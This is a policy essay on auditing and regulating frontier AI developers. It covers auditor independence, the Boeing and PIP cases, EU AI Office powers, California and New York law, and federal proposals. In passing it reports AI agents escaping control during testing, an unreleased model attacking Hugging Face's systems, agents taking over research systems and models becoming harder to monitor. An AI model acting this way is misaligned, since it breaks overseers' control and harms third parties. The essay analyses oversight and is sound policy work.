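In September 2026 leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. The government has since set deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will check whether companies meet them.

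Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was expressing personal views, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that plans to verify and audit AI safety put "the cart before the horse". Companies rarely make structured claims about safety that an auditor could prove or disprove, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Standards for internal controls won't solve this, because an auditor could confirm that every required committee met and still have no reliable way to judge the evidence it discussed.

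Auditors can still do useful work in January. They can check whether a company set its acceptance criteria before seeing the results, whether monitoring ran during dangerous tests, and whether public statements match internal ones. They can also repeat a test or try to reach the internet from an environment that is supposed to be isolated. Such checks could have exposed the missing monitoring and failed isolation behind the Hugging Face breach.

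Random sampling works well for finding common faults. If 5% of a company's monitoring records are missing and an auditor requests 60 at random, the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one gap (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only one record in 1,000 is missing, the chance falls to about 6%. An auditor looking for rare faults should therefore choose the records that matter most, such as those from cyber evaluations, and the company should not know in advance which ones.

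Until there is a standard for acceptable risk, auditors should avoid certifying that a company's controls are "adequate". They should report what they checked, which criteria they used and which of the company's conclusions they did not assess. Otherwise, customers and politicians may treat a procedural audit completed in a few weeks as proof that the models are safe.

### When Boeing's employees checked Boeing's aircraft

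The accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further and lets some manufacturers' employees carry out official checks on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them. Boeing chose and paid these employees, but they had to represent the FAA when doing the checks.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. It contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. A US House committee investigated the aircraft's certification and published its report in 2020. It found that years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and had considered the result catastrophic. Some of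 the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency.

The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. The representatives were experts with excellent access to the aircraft, but their careers depended on the company they were checking.

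An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe if the regulator is sufficiently involved. The FAA knew too little about MCAS on the 737 MAX to judge Boeing's work independently. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over who may represent it and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with those representatives' work.

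### What the PIP inspectors did not have to examine

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical silicone. Roughly 300,000 or more women around the world received them. In Europe, the manufacturer of such a device chooses and pays the organization that certifies it, called a notified body. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland, which assessed PIP's quality system and made regular visits. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the industrial silicone. French health authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010.

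A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland for failing to examine PIP's purchasing records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or inspect a manufacturer's business records, but that they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The German courts rejected the patient's claim, but in 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

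The court's rule had a serious weakness, because inspectors were unlikely to find the evidence that would require them to check the records unless they had already checked them. EU law now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples.

| | 737 MAX | PIP implants | METR's tests of Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid the checker | Boeing | PIP | Nobody; METR worked under an unpaid agreement |
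| Who chose the checker | Boeing, under FAA supervision | PIP | Anthropic |
| What the checker had to examine | Whether the design met FAA rules | The quality system, with no general duty to test implants or read business records | AI research ability, as agreed with Anthropic |
| Who was liable | Boeing, while the US government is largely immune from such claims | PIP, which went bankrupt; courts disagreed about TÜV Rheinland | No court has decided |

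Refusing payment removes one pressure on METR but not the others. Anthropic can choose a different evaluator next time, and an evaluator that loses access loses the information that makes its work valuable. An unpaid evaluator also needs other funding, which limits how many people it can employ.

Letting a company choose its auditor is dangerous even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a competent auditor has a 30% chance of mistakenly approving an unsound safety argument. If a company privately consulted three auditors who judged independently, the chance that at least one would approve the argument would be about 66% (1 − 0.7³). The company could then hire that one and never mention the others. Requiring companies to disclose every auditor they consulted would prevent much of this. It would be safer still for someone else to choose the auditor. Anthropic requires the trust to approve its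 reviewers, which only partly solves the problem because Anthropic still proposes the candidates.

The PIP case also suggests that auditors should have a duty to look beyond the documents a company selects for them. For an AI developer, this could include internal messages about incidents, discarded test results and logs of models it does not plan to release. Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts through an honest mistake, but an auditor who received only the results of that search would have missed the same incident.

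Liability would give auditors a reason to be careful, though it could discourage good ones from taking the work. A small nonprofit could not pay even a tiny fraction of the damages from a catastrophe. A more realistic rule would hold auditors responsible for failing to do the checks they promised, up to an amount they could insure, and leave the developer responsible for harm from its model.

### Secrecy, security and a shortage of auditors

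Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors publish. Anthropic points out that some safety information could help attackers and that information about training or computing power is commercially sensitive. Its August report leaves out specific ways to disable the company's monitoring, partly to keep them out of the training data of future models.

These reasons justify redacting a public report much more than withholding evidence from the auditor. Some are also stronger than others. A method for disabling a monitor should stay secret until the company fixes the weakness, but the range of an estimated speed-up might be commercially awkward to reveal but not dangerous. METR discloses whether redactions affected its findings, which helps readers tell when something important is missing. For the most important conclusions, a second independent team could examine the same secret evidence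 and publish whether it agrees with the first.

Access also creates a security risk, because every evaluator is another person a spy could bribe or deceive. Six evaluators add little risk at a company that already shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and keeping their work on company equipment should reduce it. Larger teams at several developers would be harder to protect, particularly if the same people learned the secrets of competing companies.

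The shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. If all six companies in the accord wanted a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people in total who understand frontier models well and have no disqualifying ties to the industry. Many of the best-qualified people work for AI developers, used to work for them or have friends who do. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing reports like its own.

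Dividing the work would help. Accounting and security firms could check procedures, records and network isolation, as they already do in other industries, while specialists judge the arguments about what models can do. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, considers expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access. Once specialists have designed a good test, less specialised auditors can repeat it at several companies. But someone must keep checking that the test still works, since new models may recognise it or it may be too easy for them.

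## Regulators, courts and complaints

An auditor can report that a company's safety evidence is weak, but usually only a public body can make the company act on it. The European Commission gained this power over frontier models in August 2026. American states can so far do little more than hold companies to their own promises or sue them after something goes wrong.

### What the EU can order

The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since 2 August it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million. A company can be fined just for refusing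 a request for information, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

The AI Office can evaluate a model when a company's documents do not settle whether the company complies with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, according to RGPD's copy of *Article 92*. Under *Article 93*, as published on its website, the European Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate".

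These conditions govern when the Commission may intervene. They don't define how safe a model has to be, so a developer can't use them to tell whether its evidence is enough. But the Commission doesn't have to prove that a model would cause a catastrophe, which would be almost impossible before one happened.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. Evaluators can ask for as much access as the developer's employees have, including access to the model's weights. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the tests and train a later model to pass them. The Commission also chooses any independent experts, whereas Anthropic proposes its own reviewers. When choosing experts, the Commission must consider their contracts with AI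 providers over at least the previous 12 months.

The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie breach of the Act, meaning one that the evidence shows at first sight. Before imposing a fine, it must give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

### The first requests for information

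The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, writes that companies whose models pose systemic risks received additional questions about their duties to assess and limit those risks. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that more than 30 providers received requests.

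OpenAI and Anthropic also received questions about the summer's break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the EU AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. By November the Commission was asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A company that had changed nothing would have to explain why its earlier assessment was still sufficient.

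The companies may have a legal defence, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu argues that this exclusion creates a gap, because an unreleased model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. The defence would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part in the attack if that model was already available in the EU.

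*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a European Commission spokesman who said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. But recalling a released model would do nothing about a dangerous test of an unreleased one. The Commission also has to find out about such tests. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported in August that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, had complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post.

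So far the Commission has publicly used only its mildest powers over these companies. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers urge the Commission to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

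### Who can complain in Europe

The AI Office has opened three routes for reporting suspected breaches. The table draws on PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General complaints tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the office supervises directly | No |
| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | The model provider's duties, including risk assessment | No |
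| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the provider | Suspected violations of the Act | Yes |

The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page tells the public not to use the general tool for breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of model providers. This rules out complaints that a company tested its model badly. A hospital that feared an AI-assisted cyberattack would therefore have no formal way to complain unless it also built a system on the model. It could still write to the Commission, which can investigate on its own initiative.

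A downstream company can complain about these duties, but it may depend on the model provider it accuses. It must give its name, and the provider can see the complaint when defending itself. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint and later wants to close them without a penalty, it must first let the complainant respond. This right does little for the complainant if the Commission never opens proceedings.

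An outside researcher's best chance of influencing the AI Office may be to persuade the scientific panel. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the panel as a body of 60 independent experts. An alert from the panel is a ground for evaluating a model, so a researcher with good evidence could have influence even without a right to complain, provided the panel agreed to take up the matter.

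### California and New York enforce companies' own rules

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it prohibits misleading statements about whether they do. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, as saying of the developers that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

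SB 53 sets no standard for how much evidence is enough. A company that promised very little could legally release a poorly tested model, while a company that promised a great deal could break the law with a much safer one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about a millionth of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March 2026.

A law that punishes broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI did this in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and EU rules. OpenAI's older framework commits it to halting development of a model with Critical abilities and to working with outside testers. The newer one does not require the halt, and says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. It also applies mostly to released models. The newer framework is stricter in some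 other respects, but it omits some of the most burdensome promises a developer can make.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The phrase is vague, but it would have let a court decide that a company's own standard was too low. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amended version dropped the prohibition and followed California's approach instead. Developers will have to publish and follow their own frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee the developers. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

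Illinois may go further in checking compliance. Huxiu describes legislation there that covers the development of models as well as their release, and provides for yearly third-party audits. An audit could reveal that a company had broken its rules, but it would not strengthen rules that were too weak.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early test of SB 53 shows how hard it can be to enforce a company's own safety commitments. In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required additional safeguards at this level to prevent the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

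OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

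Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to judge whether the model was autonomous. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in its tests, and that experts including its Safety Advisory Group had confirmed this. But it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on indirect tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

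The dispute was therefore about the burden of proof as well as the wording. Indirect tests were weak evidence if OpenAI had to show that the model lacked autonomy, but they could be enough if the safeguards became necessary only after someone had demonstrated autonomy. OpenAI chose the reading that allowed the release, although in other cases it has treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out.

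The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026, no court or regulator had publicly ruled on the allegation, so it was still unclear which reading the law would support. The Midas Project made a further complaint in September. OpenAI had promised in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to assign risk tiers to new models but had published none for GPT-5.6 or Astra. OpenAI said it was confident it was complying with the law. It might have assigned the tiers privately, in which case the outcome would depend on what it had promised to publish.

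Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. Regulators could treat safety frameworks the same way and require a developer to follow the stricter reading until it changed the text. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to clarify its framework before the release rather than in the accompanying report.

### What the attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

State attorneys general have had more influence over OpenAI through charity law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and when it wanted to turn its business into a more conventional company in 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. Not For Private Gain, which had opposed the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that they obtained in return.

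When OpenAI's directors make decisions about safety and security, they may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of shareholders. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can require the company to reduce risks or halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board but can observe meetings of the company's board.

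Formally, the agreements give the committee much more power than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does. OpenAI wrote the framework before the restructuring and has not updated it to include the committee's authority. But the agreements regulate the directors' motives without specifying how safe a model must be. A director could sincerely believe that humanity would benefit from an early release, and an attorney general would find it hard to prove that money had influenced the decision.

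Nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, but had not named anyone when Not For Private Gain published its report in September. The group found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's powers, so outsiders can't tell which decisions count as matters of "safety and security".

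Company leaders must meet regularly with California's attorney general, who can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. This is useful for a state without much technical knowledge, but it would be hard to repeat elsewhere because most AI developers did not begin as charities and don't need an attorney general's agreement to reorganise.

### California takes OpenAI to court

The Hugging Face breach led several states to question OpenAI's judgement directly. In a letter of 4 August, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published with others, they wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* puts the coalition at 15 states. California had opened a formal investigation by the end of August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29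 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI had recently told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but would not provide detailed information about all of these incidents. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

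The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53 would have been awkward to use because the breach fell outside its disclosure rules, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Public nuisance law has the advantage of not depending on what a company promised. If a court finds that the company's conduct unreasonably endangered the public, it can order the company to remove the danger.

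If California wins, a judge could decide what isolation and monitoring OpenAI needs before it runs similar tests. The ruling would be close to a public standard of sufficiency, at least for one company and one kind of test. But it would come after the harm, from a judge who may have no experience with AI. Public nuisance cases are better suited to dealing with a repeated danger than to preventing the first catastrophe.

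### Objecting that the evidence is too weak

A US medical device maker can challenge the FDA's refusal to approve a high-risk device. The company has 30 days to petition for a review, either by a formal hearing or by a committee of outside experts, and it can later go to court. The law also lets "any interested person" seek a review when the FDA approves a device. The agency publishes a detailed summary of the safety evidence for each approved device, which gives critics specific claims to dispute. Anyone can also file a citizen petition asking the FDA to change or withdraw a decision.

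Outsiders have more trouble in court because they need standing, which generally means that the decision has injured them or is about to. In 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a challenge to the FDA's looser rules for the abortion drug mifepristone. The doctors who sued neither prescribed nor used the drug, and the court held that they had not shown an injury that gave them standing. It therefore did not decide whether the FDA's evidence was good enough.

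The same problem would be worse for AI. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people in the United States. That is an average of ten deaths a year, but if the risk is spread evenly over 340 million people, each person's yearly chance of being killed is only about 1 in 34 million. Almost nobody could show a serious personal injury in advance, even though the total risk is large. But if a regulator blocks the model's release, the developer can easily show that it is losing money.

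EU law has a similar imbalance. A company can ask the EU's courts to cancel a fine or order against it. Anyone else who thinks the Commission was too lenient must usually show that the decision affects them directly and individually, which would be difficult when the risk is to everyone.

In the United States, a developer doesn't need approval to release a frontier model, so there is usually no official decision to appeal. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek its penalties, so a group like the Midas Project can publish an allegation but can't sue to enforce a framework.

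Employees have the best information, and SB 53 protects those responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. An employee who thinks the tests were too weak to justify a release might not be able to show either, so the law gives less protection to warnings that the size of a danger is unknown. At a company testing a new model, these may be more common than warnings about a known danger.

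A version of the citizen petition could help by letting any interested person submit a reasoned objection to a developer's published safety evidence. A regulator would have to answer in writing within a fixed time, but could reject repetitive or frivolous objections in one sentence. Objectors could not stop a release, but they would no longer have to wait for an injury to get a response.

### Proposals to give governments the decision

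Three major proposals for regulating frontier AI were before members of the US Congress in early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI made their own proposals in November.

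| Proposal | Who would decide | Test |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Federal regulator | Whether a model is dangerous enough to block, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Federal regulator | Whether to approve an advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Federal regulator, with government evaluators inside companies | Whether a model is dangerous; the government could also limit how fast capabilities grow |
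| Amodei's plan | Government, using companies' risk assessments and outside tests | Whether training is too risky to continue |
| OpenAI's plan | Not specified | Whether safeguards are adequate at each shared threshold |

The MONITOR Act would put the burden of proof on the developer, who could not release a model until the regulator approved it. Under a law that only lets the regulator block a model, the regulator would have to find a reason to do so. That difference could matter more than the wording of the test.

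The draft SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could then seek compensation without relying on a state to sue. But the draft has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Developers will probably release several generations of models in that time.

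In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. A fixed wait is easy to enforce and gives evaluators time to work. But it does not specify what they must find before the wait ends, so it would also need an acceptance criterion.

OpenAI wants developers to agree on a series of thresholds and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not proposed a specific cut-off for that check or the evidence needed to pass it. It suggests judging when a model reaches a threshold partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text (lower is better).

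Perplexity is convenient because developers already measure it, but scores are hard to compare because they are usually calculated per token, and models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall. If one divides it into 1,300 tokens and has a perplexity of 8, the other, which divides it into 1,000 larger tokens, has a perplexity of about 15 (8¹·³). Developers would have to use the same text and adjust for its length. Even then, a perplexity score would only show when a model needed closer examination, not whether people could monitor it.

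### Capture, delay and expertise

Critics worry that AI companies would write these rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Large companies can absorb the expense of risk assessments and months of waiting, which might ruin a smaller competitor. Limiting the rules to the most capable models would reduce this problem, since few small companies build them, but a new competitor would still have to meet every requirement as it caught up.

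Companies can also gain from how a rule is worded. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. Constantin reports that the company wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not clearly cover agents that took over OpenAI's own research systems, because OpenAI is not a third party. Lawmakers could accept the main idea and write a broader definition.

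Delay is a stronger objection when the rules apply to only one country. The leading US companies are so close in capability that a company could lose its lead if its model alone were held for a 90-day review. If all of them face the same review, their ranking might not change much, but foreign developers could gain on them. A deadline for the regulator would limit the delay, but lawmakers would have to decide whether missing it means automatic approval, which would release models before the review was finished, or automatic refusal, which could block models only because the regulator was short of staff.

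Governments may not have enough experts to do the work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The outside review of Google DeepMind's argument about scheming took about four person-months for one risk. At that rate, a regulator reviewing four risks for each of 20 new models a year would need about 320 person-months, or about 27 full-time reviewers. This estimate excludes running tests, investigating incidents and defending decisions in court.

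Since 2002, the FDA has dealt with a similar shortage partly by charging device makers for reviewing their applications and using the money to hire staff. In return, it agrees to targets for how quickly it reaches decisions. AI developers could easily afford such fees, but a regulator that depended on the fees would have to renegotiate its budget regularly with the companies it might need to stop.
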